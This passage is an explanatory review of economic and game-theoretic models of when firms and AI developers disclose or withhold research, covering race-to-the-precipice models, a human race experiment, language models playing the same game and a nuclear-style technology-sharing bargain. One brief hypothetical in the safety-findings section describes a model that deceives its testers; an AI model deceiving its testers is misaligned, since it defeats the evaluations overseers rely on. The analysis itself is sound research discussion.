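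They tested this with 1,797 announcements of patent applications in US press releases from 2015 to 2021. At least one firm made an announcement in 35% of the 159 industries resembling the first kind and in 30% of the 151 resembling the second, a difference that could easily arise by chance. The relationship became clearer when they used a finer measure of competition and accounted for the number of very small firms. Announcements were also less common in industries where companies described their products in similar terms, which the economists used as a stand-in for similar research.

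These are correlations between industries, so they cannot show why any particular firm made an announcement or kept quiet. One other result supports Bhattacharya and Ritter. Industries where a larger share of firms had fewer than five employees had more announcements, as one would expect if small firms were trying to attract investors.

Leading AI developers read the same papers and train similar models, so their research is highly similar. By this reasoning, OpenAI's announcement of o1 should have encouraged its rivals, and a leader that cared only about rivals would have said nothing. But OpenAI could hardly sell o1 without telling customers what it could do. Also, the follower in the model eventually learns how the invention works from a published patent application, while OpenAI's rivals had no such application to wait for.

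### Silence about dead ends

Firms have even less reason to reveal their failures. Akcigit and Liu's *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* (working paper 2013, journal article 2016) models two firms that start on the same risky line of research, which may lead to a large prize or a dead end. There is also a safe line, which will eventually yield a smaller prize to the firm that finishes first. Successes are public, because a firm has to patent or publish to profit from them, but failures are private.

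A firm that reaches a dead end on the risky line moves to the safe line without telling anyone. It has the safe line to itself as long as its rival stays on the risky one. The rival spends time and money repeating the first firm's failure.

Silence causes another loss, because it can make a firm abandon a line that is actually good. A firm that has found nothing grows more pessimistic as time passes, since its rival would have announced a success but not a dead end. While both firms follow this strategy, the firm's estimate of the chance that the risky line is good after *t* months is:

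p ÷ (1 + (1 − p) × r × t)

Here *p* is the firm's initial estimate and *r* is its rival's monthly rate of discovery. Akcigit and Liu chose numbers to resemble drug development. The slower firm starts with an estimate of one in six, and its rival makes discoveries at a rate of 6.5% a month. After 36 months without news, the slower firm's estimate has fallen to about 6% and it switches to the safe line. But the rival may have been unlucky and still be working on a good idea. In simulations, the slower firm gave up in this way in almost 12% of contests. The faster firm never did, because a lack of news from a slow rival is weaker evidence of a dead end.

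| For each successful risky drug | Firms hide dead ends | Firms share everything |
|---|---|---|
| Research time, both firms added together | 14.9 years | 11 years |
| Cost | $499 million | $382 million |

Nearly all of the value firms lose comes from repeated failures. Akcigit and Liu warn that giving up early would matter much more if the losses also included the harm to patients who wait longer for a drug.

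Firms hide dead ends even if the safe line is worth only $1 after costs, and this destroys about $19 million of value, or 12% of the total. The result follows from the assumption that a firm gains nothing by reporting a failure, so even a tiny benefit from staying quiet is enough to make it do so. This suggests that a small reward for reporting could make a large difference.

Akcigit and Liu propose such a reward. Both firms deposit money with a mediator, and the first to report a dead end receives a payment from the other. The payment must be large enough that a firm reports at once and doesn't leave the scheme to exploit what it knows. If the safe line is worth $10 million after costs, the slower firm must receive about $4.7 million for a report and the faster firm about $1.8 million. The slower firm needs more because it will face a stronger competitor on the safe line after reporting.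 These payments would recover about $22 million of lost value.

Akcigit and Liu do not present this as a practical plan, since the right payments depend on details that a mediator would rarely know. Firms must also be able to prove that a line of research is a dead end, which is very hard in AI. If DeepSeek had sold its early failures with small models as a dead end, its rivals would have paid to abandon the approach behind R1. A dishonest developer could sell a misleading report like this on purpose.

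### Credit for partial progress

DeepSeek did publish two failed approaches for free, and academic scientists routinely share results. The desire for credit may explain some of this, but it also gives scientists a reason for secrecy, because most of the credit goes to whoever finishes first. Michael Strevens (2017) asks how scientists come to share despite this incentive in *Scientific Sharing, Communism, and the Social Contract*. ("Communism" here means the norm that scientists should share their findings.) One of his examples is the contest to build the TEA laser.

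Strevens considers research groups that would all succeed eventually, and asks how sharing changes each group's chance of being first. If sharing speeds up every group by the same factor, these chances stay the same. Suppose one group, Alder, would need 12 months on average to make a discovery and another, Birch, would need 24, and that each has the same chance of success every month. Alder then has a two-thirds chance of being first. If sharing halves both times, Alder's chance is still two-thirds and the discovery comes sooner. But if sharing brings both down to 10 months, Alder's chance drops to one-half, which gives it a reason to refuse to share.

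When sharing helps everyone equally, all groups should be willing to sign an agreement to share everything. Each would still do best by reading the others' work and hiding its own, so Strevens thinks the norm of sharing needs a social contract to support it. It may be hard to get AI developers to sign, because a developer that believes it is ahead will expect its rivals to gain more from the exchange.

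Heesen argues in *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science* that scientists often have enough reason to share without any contract. In his model, a project has several stages, and a scientist who completes one can publish it for credit or hide it to get a head start on the next. A scientist who hides a stage risks someone else publishing it first.

In a simple example, two equally fast scientists compete to complete two equally hard stages, each worth 1 unit of credit. A scientist who has just completed the first stage can publish it and collect 1. She then has a 50% chance of winning the second, for an expected total of 1.5. If she hides it, there is a 50% chance that she finishes the second stage before her rival finishes the first, and she collects 2. Otherwise the rival publishes the first stage and they compete on equal terms for the second, which gives her 0.5 on average. Her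 expected total from hiding is 1.25, so she publishes.

If the second stage is worth 9 instead, publishing gives her 5.5 on average and hiding gives her 7.25. In this example, hiding is better for her whenever the second stage is worth more than twice the first. Heesen proves that scientists will share if the early stages earn at least as much credit relative to their difficulty as the later ones.

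AI companies probably don't meet this condition, since most of their revenue comes from finished models. Their researchers may come closer, because a paper on an intermediate result can build a career. So some pressure to publish may come from employees whose interests differ from their employer's. The OpenAI employee who feared being beaten to publication over GPT-3 had the same worry as Heesen's scientists.

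### Whether safety findings are easier to share

Strevens's result suggests that AI developers should all be willing to promise to share safety findings, if sharing them leaves the odds of winning the race unchanged and every developer wants to avoid an accident. A developer keeps quiet about a capability finding when sharing it would lower its own odds. But a safety finding, such as a better test for deception, does not seem to help anyone win.

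The argument holds for some findings, but whether a finding concerns safety or capability does not always determine whether it changes the odds. Suppose Birch has a model that could beat Alder's but has delayed its release for six months because the model sometimes deceives its testers. If Alder explains how to train this behavior away, Birch can release its model almost at once. This safety finding removes Birch's delay and does nothing for Alder, so a leader may withhold it for the same reason it would withhold a faster training method.

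A developer may also want its rival to repeat a safety failure. Say Alder learns that a popular training method makes models deceptive. If it says nothing, Birch will waste several months, which is worth 5 to Alder. But Birch might miss the problem and release the model, and Alder would lose 100 from the resulting accident. Alder does better to warn Birch if it thinks the chance of such an accident is above 5%. Alder would stay silent about an ordinary dead end, which carries no risk of an accident, so safety findings are easier to share in this respect. However, a developer that considers accidents very unlikely will still keep quiet.

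The best findings to share are those that reveal a danger without helping anyone release sooner, such as a test for deception or an account of an accident. Birch must also be able to trust these findings, which was the difficulty in the model of early-warning systems.

### Where AI developers differ from the firms in these models

In all these economic models, the innovator controls what others learn from it. Others can also learn about an AI developer's work when employees leave, when customers study its AI system's answers and when news leaks. A developer that expects its method to get out within months gives up less by publishing it, so it may publish more than the economic models predict. But publishing then proves less to investors, because a weak developer would also have little to lose by doing so.

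The economists also treat faster innovation as a benefit, and most have no reason to consider harm to both firms. Their predictions about what firms will reveal may therefore hold for a dangerous technology even if their conclusions about what firms should reveal do not. If a mediator like Akcigit and Liu's succeeded in AI, developers would reach dangerous capabilities sooner, as well as useful ones. If a follower quit after a disclosure, as in Gill's model, the leader might feel less pressure to hurry. Still, wasted research is a poor way to slow development, because developers that repeat each other's failures are not using that time to work on safety.

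## Models of a race in which developers learn how far ahead their rivals are

A developer can also reveal only its position in the race, which may lead a rival to slow down or speed up. Two formal models address which response is more likely and how it affects the risk of an accident.

### Racing to the Precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a *capability*, meaning how well it would do if it took no precautions, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so:

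score = capability − safety

The team with the highest score wins and builds its AI. The winner's safety level is also the chance that the AI works as intended. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30% chance of a disaster that hurts every team equally, whatever precautions the losers took.

A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins and the rival's AI works, the team's payoff is 1 minus its *enmity*. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

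Capabilities vary at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. A high µ means that skill matters more than cutting corners, because dropping all precautions never adds more than 1 to a score. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know. With *n* teams, and a cap of 1 on every safety level, the results are:

| What each team knows | Safety level |
|---|---|
| No capabilities, not even its own | µ ÷ (enmity × *n*) |
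| Only its own capability | own capability ÷ (1 + enmity × (*n* − 1)) |
| Every team's capability | The leader chooses its gap over the second team ÷ enmity |

The top row is the easiest to derive. Two teams that know nothing have an even chance of winning. If one cuts its safety level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01 ÷ µ, and winning instead of losing is worth the team's safety level times its enmity. But the team loses 0.01 of safety in the half of cases it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss are equal at a safety level of µ ÷ (2 × enmity).

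Suppose that µ is 1.44 and enmity is 0.8. Two teams are racing: Alder, with a capability of 1.26, and Birch, with a capability of 0.9. If neither team knows its own or its rival's capability, both choose a safety level of 0.9. Alder wins, and the chance of disaster is 10%. If each team knows only its own capability, Alder chooses 0.7 and Birch chooses 0.5. Alder still wins, but the chance of disaster rises to 30%.

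If both capabilities are public, the gap is 0.36, so Alder chooses a safety level of 0.36 ÷ 0.8 = 0.45 and the chance of disaster is 55%. This is the highest level that keeps Birch from trying to overtake. Alder's score is 0.81, so Birch could win only by cutting its own safety below 0.09, and its AI would then work less than 9% of the time. If Birch stays behind, Alder's AI works 45% of the time and Birch gets 0.2 when it does, so Birch's average payoff is 0.09, slightly more than it could get by winning. If Alder had chosen a safety level of 0.6, Birch could have won with a level of almost 0.24, for an average payoff almost twice the 0.12 it would get by losing.

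If Alder's rival is instead Cedar, whose capability is 0.36, the gap is 0.9, which is more than the enmity. If Alder knows the gap, it takes full precautions and there is no risk. If Alder knew only its own capability, it would still choose a precaution level of 0.7, leaving a 30% risk, because it could not rule out a rival like Birch. Revealing the gap therefore removes a 30% risk when the rival is Cedar, but raises the risk by 25 percentage points when the rival is Birch.

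### Why more knowledge can be worse

The average effect depends on how often teams turn out to be close. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| µ | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

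Complete ignorance is always at least as safe as the alternatives. This is partly because, when teams learn their own capabilities, strong teams have room to take more precautions than weak ones, and doing so brings their scores closer together. In the example above, capabilities range from 0 to 1.44, but scores range only from 0 to 0.64. With scores this close, a team can overtake more rivals with a small cut in safety, so every team cuts further than it would under complete ignorance.

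Whether the risk is higher when teams know their rivals' capabilities as well as their own depends on µ and on enmity. If teams know only their own capability, only weak teams take big risks, so the winner is dangerous only when all the teams are weak. If everyone's capability is public, two strong teams also take big risks when their capabilities are close. As µ grows, two teams are less likely to be close, but the chance that both are weak falls faster. Doubling µ from 2 to 4 cuts the risk to a quarter when capabilities are private, but only to about half when they are public.

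The bottom row shows the opposite result because, when enmity is low, a follower that knows it is well behind still benefits if the leader's AI works, so it has something to lose by gambling. This is one reason Armstrong and colleagues recommend reducing enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) studies one way to do so, in which every developer promises to give away a share of any enormous profits. Suppose that Alder and Birch each pledge half, and regard a donation by the winner as 40% as bad as a disaster. Their effective enmity falls from 0.8 to 0.5, and Alder's safety level rises from 0.45 to 0.72. Bova and colleagues also find that firms that made such a pledge early would rarely want to withdraw after learning each other's capabilities.

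Adding teams makes the race more dangerous if capabilities are public or completely unknown. If each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can make the race safer when µ is high, because the winner is less likely to be weak. For example, at an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 5, the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1% with five. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, firms race when their number exceeds a critical level, even though reaching the goal has negative expected value for them.

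The condition that Armstrong and colleagues found safest is probably no longer available. They thought it was close to the situation in 2013, when research groups knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Today's leading developers know much more about their own capability, so the practical choice is whether to keep that information private or make it public.

### Decisiveness

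In the 2013 model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. Their players are states, but the payoffs are the same. The chance of winning is now:

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*m* × lead in score))

The number *m* is the race's *decisiveness*, or how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. If *m* is 0, each side has an even chance whatever it does. As *m* grows without limit, the race becomes the one that Armstrong and colleagues described. A lead of 0.1 has these effects:

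| Decisiveness | Leader's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 55% |
| 6 | 65% |
| 20 | 88% |
| 50 | 99% |

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low for a new kind of technology, when nobody knows which approach will work, and high when developers are improving an established one.

If rivals know that they are exactly level, each chooses a safety level of 2 ÷ (decisiveness × enmity), up to a maximum of 1. At an enmity of 0.9, they take full precautions when decisiveness is 2, but their safety level falls to 0.37 when it is 6 and to 0.11 when it is 20. When decisiveness is low, the race depends largely on luck, so cutting corners gains too little to justify the danger, even against an equal. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager suggest in a shorter summary that this is why leading AI developers kept investing in safety while publishing results that showed how close they were.

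Telling developers where they stand therefore has two opposed effects. Rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less, because the leader has room to take precautions and the follower has little hope of catching up, but those who learn that they are close cut safety. The second effect grows quickly with decisiveness. In the main numerical example of Emery-Xu and colleagues, with a µ of 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public information is safer than private information below a decisiveness of about 6 and more dangerous above it.

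A simpler race shows where the difference comes from. Suppose that each developer is either weak, with a capability of 0, or strong, with a capability of 1. Each is equally likely, and enmity is 1. Under private information a developer knows only its own type. The equilibria of the race give these chances of disaster:

| Pair | How often | *m* = 2, private | *m* = 2, public | *m* = 6, private | *m* = 6, public |
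|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both weak | 25% | 14% | 0% | 69% | 67% |
| Both strong | 25% | 0% | 0% | 19% | 67% |
| One of each | 50% | 2% | 8% | 21% | 19% |
| Average | | 4.5% | 3.9% | 32% | 43% |

At a decisiveness of 2, disclosure helps two weak developers. Without it, each fears that the other is strong and cuts its safety level to 0.86. When they learn that they are equally weak, both take full precautions.

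At 6, disclosure does the most harm when both developers are strong. Each chooses a safety level of 0.81 while it thinks its rival may well be weak, but drops to 0.33 when both learn that the other is strong. Unequal pairs benefit slightly, because the leader learns that its rival is weak and raises its safety level from 0.81 to 0.95.

Disclosure does much more harm in the decisive race than good in the other one, and in this example the benefit disappears if decisiveness is 1.9 instead of 2, where private information is slightly safer. A follower that learns it is behind gambles more when it has nothing to lose, and in a race with a lot of luck it sometimes wins. The formula that Emery-Xu and colleagues use for private information may also overstate the danger in such races, because it applies luck to capability, while their description of the contest applies it to the score. Their warning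 about decisive races is therefore better supported than their case for openness in less decisive ones. If decisiveness is low enough, developers take full precautions in every condition and disclosure makes no difference.

How far behind a follower must be before it gives up also depends on how hostile the rivals are. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related model of races between states, a follower that is not very capable, or whose rivalry with the leader is only moderate, avoids risky technology until it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an earlier version, in which a larger gap lowers the risk between mild rivals but raises it between bitter ones.

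In both main models so far, only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's tests are dangerous too. Each side then benefits less from its own caution, so it takes fewer precautions. If both sides contribute equally to the danger, enmity is 0.9 and neither side knows its own or its rival's capability, safety levels fall to 55% of what they would be if only the winner could cause a disaster (unless the cap of 1 applies). AI development probably resembles this version more closely, since a developer in second place can also have a serious accident.

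### Missiles, satellites and bombs

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with races between states. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". He hoped the United States would give up if it thought it was far behind, but it built missiles as fast as it could. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 long-range missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the boast failed because the Soviet Union offered no proof, so the Americans had only their own estimates, which made them fear they were behind.

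In October 1957 the Soviet Union proved it could put a satellite into orbit by launching Sputnik. President Eisenhower had known about the Soviet program but had not made speed a priority for his own. After the launch he did, and the first American satellite followed four months later. The two sides were close, and public information started a race. By contrast, South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret from 1979, and no rival sped up its own program in response.

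These cases fit the model but do not test it, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations, one for each combination of a large or small gap and public or private information. The effects of the missile boast and Sputnik are also hard to separate, because the same government did both in the same month, facing the same rival and using closely related rockets. The United States might have built its missiles just as fast without the boast.

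The atomic bomb shows how decisiveness can change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a bomb. Secrecy and spending rose, and the government went ahead with the first test although some of its physicists still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere.

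AI seems to have moved in the same direction. Since GPT-3 and the scaling laws, a lead in computing power has been more likely to produce a lead in results. In 2023 Emery-Xu and colleagues warned against overreacting to hype about language models, and cited experts who thought transformative AI was decades away. Progress since has been much faster than those experts expected. If decisiveness has risen, publishing exact standings is riskier now than it was in 2023.

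### An experiment with people

Both models describe players who calculate perfectly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people compete against each other online in an idealised AI race. They recruited 471 participants, of whom 340 finished and 338 were included in the main analysis.

Participants played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round, both chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also paid more at once:

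| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had moved furthest won 100 points, worth £2. But the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 90% group, a winner who had always played Unsafe had a 10% chance of keeping their earnings.

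People played Unsafe about 56% of the time both when the maximum risk was 60% and when it was 90%. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han had registered a prediction that the rate would be lower at 90%. In the 10% group, which they added later, the rate was 64%. People's general attitude to risk, measured with a choice of gambles before the race, did not predict how often they played Unsafe, contrary to the researchers' other main registered prediction.

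They then looked for other explanations. The best predictor of a participant's move was the rival's last move. If the rival had just played Unsafe, the odds that the participant would play Unsafe next roughly doubled. Position also seemed to matter. When both players had just played Safe, each extra step a participant was behind raised the odds of Unsafe by about a third.

The evidence for this second effect is much weaker than the title suggests. The effect is barely statistically significant in one version of the full analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other (p = 0.113). It also reverses if the participant had just played Unsafe. In a simpler analysis that does not distinguish these situations, people who were ahead played Unsafe slightly more often, though this could also be chance. One likely reason is that playing Unsafe had put them ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge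 that the analysis was exploratory and does not establish causation.

The experiment also does not test whether a race becomes more dangerous when competitors can see how far ahead their rivals are. Every participant could always see the rival's progress, earnings and accumulated risk, so there was no comparison group without this information. A setback in the experiment hurt only the winner, whereas a disaster in the formal models hurts everyone. Still, participants responded strongly to a rival's last move, which suggests that people react to what a rival does as well as to how far ahead it is. Evidence that a rival is cutting corners may therefore make a race more dangerous than evidence that the rival is winning would.

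### Language models as players

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to seven language models, with 60 records of play from each. Over the first five rounds, they played Unsafe at very different rates:

| Player | Share of Unsafe moves |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
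| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano played Unsafe almost as often as people did, but people responded mainly to the rival's last move, while GPT-5.4-nano did not respond strongly to anything. Like people, Claude Sonnet 5 responded mainly to the rival, though it played Unsafe much less often. The gap between the players was the best predictor of GPT-5-nano's choices. People also differed from one another far more than copies of any one model did.

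In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading and 33% when it was last, as a fear of falling behind would produce. But when the researchers told it that it represented an executive with a strong appetite for risk, it played Unsafe 63% of the time when leading and 50% when last. Pham and colleagues think the reversal may come from the same problem as in the human data, which is that a player who often plays Unsafe tends to get ahead. Such descriptions of the executive changed the models' choices far more than their position in the race did. Among the models given the full range of descriptions, Unsafe play was 50 to 98 percentage points higher with the boldest description than with the most cautious.

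It is also unclear how well the models followed the game. When Pham and colleagues tested a small older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time. Larger models may do much better. Even so, the results mostly show that a model's conduct in such a race depends on the model and its instructions, so they are poor evidence of how the people running an AI company would respond to news about a rival.

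### What outsiders can see

The players in these models learn each other's capability more directly than real developers, who infer it from benchmark scores, releases and spending. Each of these reveals something slightly different.

Benchmark scores and releases show what a developer has achieved after taking precautions, which is closer to the models' "score" than to capability. A developer with a score of 0.56 could have a capability of 1.26 and a safety level of 0.7, like Alder in the earlier example, or a capability of 0.9 and a safety level of 0.34. The first could speed up a great deal by dropping its precautions, while the second has few left to drop. A rival that cannot tell them apart may mistake a careful leader for a developer that is only as capable as itself and takes fewer precautions. Benchmarks can also make a follower look more capable than it is, as they did with the small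 models distilled from R1.

Spending is closer to capability, because it shows how much a developer could do if it chose to. Rivals can estimate spending from company accounts, chip purchases and new data centers, often before any results appear. But spending does not show how efficiently a developer uses its chips. Alder needs only a quarter of the usual computing power, so rivals who judged it by its spending would think it a quarter as strong as it is.

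These facts are also all out of date by the time rivals see them, as with DeepMind's Gopher. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models an AI race with this delay, citing METR on the difference between public and internal systems. In the model, a firm's internal capabilities become visible to rivals, and begin to produce profits and risks, only after a deployment lag. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models whether countries would agree to a moratorium on superintelligence, leaves uncertainty about the gap between rivals to future work.

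The delay between building a model and releasing it can hide a large gap or make one appear where none exists. Suppose Alder and Birch release equally good models on the same day, but Alder's best internal model is six months ahead of its release and Birch's is only one month ahead. The public record shows a tie, the most dangerous situation in a decisive race, although Alder is five months ahead. If the two were level but Birch had delayed its release, the record might instead have shown Alder comfortably ahead. Alder would then have taken more precautions than if it had known the truth.

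Real developers therefore fall between the private-information and public-information cases. Each knows its own capability fairly well, but its information about rivals is some months old. The faster AI improves, the less a developer can tell from that information about who is ahead today.

Developers also choose much of what others see, as firms do in the economic models, but in both race models the players' information is fixed from the start and always correct. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented the missile race. But in 1957 the Soviet Union had very few missiles, and its government was trying to look strong, so it did not want to prove how few it had.

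## A model in which the leader shares technology and the follower stops racing

Besides revealing or hiding its lead, a leader that fears a race can offer the follower technology in return for staying out. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) work out when two rivals would keep such a bargain with nobody to enforce it. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which helps countries use nuclear power and inspects them to check that they are not building bombs. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization, released the paper as a preliminary draft, and no journal seems to have published it since. Some of its results come from numerical calculation rather than proof.

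### One period of the race

The players are two states. Stafford and Trager count what each one knows in units, and each discovery builds on the one before, like the rungs of a ladder. Somewhere up the ladder is a breakthrough, "transformative AI", but neither player knows how high. Each period goes like this:

1. Each player decides whether to do research, which costs 1.
2. A player that does research may make a discovery and climb one rung. Separately, it may cause an accident, which hurts both players equally.
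3. If a discovery takes a player higher than anyone has been before, there is a fixed chance that it is the breakthrough. If it is, the race ends.
4. If the race continues, the player with more knowledge decides how many units to give the other, from none to the whole gap. The recipient can use them without risking an accident, because the leader has already tested them.

Each unit of knowledge produces a basic payoff in every period. The players split this payoff equally if both have the unit; otherwise the one who has it receives all of it. In every period after the breakthrough, the winner also receives a prize and the loser suffers a loss. Unlike the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model, the players do not choose a level of precaution, and they can reduce accidents only by doing less research.

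Under the bargain, only the leader does research. Whenever it makes a discovery, it keeps the breakthrough to itself and gives the follower one older unit of technology, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader fails to share, or the follower does any research, both go back to racing permanently. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* uses a similar threat of future racing to make two firms slow down without sharing anything.

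### Too close, too far and in between

Stafford and Trager illustrate the bargain with a discount factor of 0.95, so a payoff one period away is worth 95% as much as the same payoff today. An income of 1 in every future period is worth 19 now. Research produces a discovery 40% of the time, and each new discovery has a 10% chance of being the breakthrough. The basic payoff is 0.9, the prize is 1 and the loss is 4. Each player that does research causes expected accident damage of 0.25 per period to itself and another 0.25 to its rival.

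With these numbers, both players race without a bargain, however far apart they are. A follower that climbs a rung the leader has already reached earns 0.45 in every later period, which is worth 8.55 today. A 40% chance of that is worth 3.42, much more than the 1.25 the follower loses to research costs and its own accidents.

Stafford and Trager plot each player's incentives as a graph. The values below follow from their rules and are what each player expects to gain in future, beyond the income from what it already knows. The leader's figures apply just after a discovery, when it has to decide whether to share.

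| Gap | Leader shares | Leader keeps its knowledge | Follower accepts the bargain | Follower races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.8 | 23.7 | −2.4 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 26.8 | 26.0 | −2.4 | −4.7 |
| 3 | 26.8 | 27.3 | −2.4 | −8.2 |
| 4 | 26.8 | 28.0 | −2.4 | −10.2 |

The follower's value under the bargain is negative because it gives up the breakthrough and eventually suffers the loss. At a gap of 1, the follower prefers to race because it has a good enough chance of overtaking the leader. At a gap of 2, it would rather take the shared knowledge, and the leader would rather share than risk being overtaken. At a gap of 3 or more, the follower would still accept, but the risk of being overtaken is too small for the leader to give up 8.55 with every unit it shares.

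The leader and follower can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect. In their model, it occurs when discoveries are frequent, each has a low chance of being the breakthrough, the basic payoff is in a middle range, and the stakes of the breakthrough are high.

Higher stakes help the bargain because the leader is the one making a sacrifice, and it does so only if it fears losing enough. If the loss in the example is 1 instead of 4, the follower accepts the bargain even at a gap of 1, but the leader has less to fear from losing. It gains 27.9 by keeping its knowledge and only 26.8 by sharing it, so it doesn't share.

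Their other main result, the Hopeless Laggard effect, is that a follower far enough behind stays out of the race, which is closer to what most people would expect. Stafford and Trager prove that this happens only if the basic payoff is below a certain threshold. If the basic payoff in the example were 0.3 instead of 0.9, a follower with no hope of winning would give up without being offered anything, because it would expect 1.14 from a period of research that costs it 1.25. The effect can also occur when accidents would do so much damage that the leader keeps sharing just to stop the follower from causing them. In the example, raising the expected damage from 0.25 to 0.5 is enough to make the leader share at any gap.

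### Why paying the follower may fail

The leader could offer money instead of technology. A single payment doesn't work, because the follower can take it and keep racing. The problem with regular payments is that the gap between the two developers grows while the leader is paying.

Suppose Alder pays Birch to do no research, and both know that Birch would give up for good if it were 10 steps behind. Alder will stop paying at that point. When the gap is 9, Birch knows it is about to lose both the payments and its chance of winning, so it starts racing. Alder therefore has no reason to pay at 9. Birch can foresee this at 8, and the same reasoning applies at every smaller gap, so they never make the deal.

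Sharing technology avoids this because Birch rises one rung whenever Alder does. Birch's threat to resume racing is as strong after 50 discoveries as it was at the beginning, and Alder still has the same reason to keep its promise.

Payments work in some versions of the model, including some where sharing does not. If discoveries are rare, even the last stage of payments may last so long that the follower is content to wait. Stafford and Trager find that sharing has the advantage over payments when discoveries come quickly but the breakthrough is probably far away. The political scientist William Spaniel uses another formal model to argue that rivals can make credible concessions to persuade a rising state not to build nuclear weapons. The two results are compatible because a state that could still build a bomb next year keeps its leverage, while a follower that takes money in a fast technology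 race loses a little leverage with every discovery the leader makes.

### When the players can cheat

So far each player can see everything the other does. Stafford and Trager also study what happens when one of them can't.

In one extension, the follower can do research in secret. It cannot make much use of its secret discoveries without revealing them, and an accident would expose it. But it keeps receiving units from the leader, so it can gamble on reaching the breakthrough without falling further behind. In some cases the follower does better by taking this gamble, and the leader, expecting this, refuses to share at all. In others the follower does better by keeping its promise, even without monitoring, because the breakthrough is too distant or accidents are too likely or too damaging.

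In the other extension, the follower cannot see whether the leader has made a discovery, so the leader promises to share one unit of technology on a fixed schedule, such as every five periods. The gap between them then widens or narrows with the leader's luck. An unlucky leader may have nothing new to share when a unit is due. The follower cannot tell bad luck from cheating, so the bargain ends. For some parameter values, both players are still willing to start such a bargain.

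These results are encouraging but limited. In each extension, only one player lacks information about the other, whereas leading AI developers probably all have partial information about each other. Stafford and Trager point out that large-scale cheating would require visible hiring and purchases, which still seems right for the largest training runs. This is less reassuring for research on small models, where AI agents can now test thousands of ideas without new staff.

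Players in this model meet repeatedly, so they can use information about their rivals to catch and punish cheating as well as to decide how much risk to take. This lets them make promises that would not otherwise be credible. Players meet only once in the race models of Armstrong and of Emery-Xu and their colleagues, where they can use such information only for the latter, and learning that a race is close can make it more dangerous.

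### The nuclear bargain

Stafford and Trager's real-world example is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in July 1968 and came into force in March 1970, according to Mint's *What is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and agree to IAEA inspections of their nuclear activities. In return, they have a right to share in equipment, materials and information for peaceful nuclear uses.

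The United States and the Soviet Union did not originally plan this exchange. By the end of 1966, they had agreed only that the treaty should stop the spread of weapons technology. Many other countries objected to a permanent division between those with nuclear weapons and those without. American intelligence had judged in 1958 that some of these objecting countries could build a bomb within a decade. The superpowers began revising the text in 1967, and the final version guaranteed access to civilian technology.

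This resembles the Goldilocks effect. The superpowers made concessions because several countries were close enough to worry them, and most of those countries accepted because they were not too close. The political scientist Tristan Volpe found a similar pattern in later negotiations. In an article for the NPS Foundation, he writes that the bargaining power a country gets from its ability to build a bomb rises and then falls as that ability grows. His explanation for the fall differs from the model's. In the model, a follower that is very close prefers to race, while Volpe argues that a country with a very advanced program has trouble convincing others that it will hold back. A 2017 Carnegie Endowment study likewise concluded that inducements to give up uranium enrichment and fuel reprocessing might work on newcomers such as Saudi Arabia or Jordan, but probably not on countries with mature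 programs, such as Japan and South Korea.

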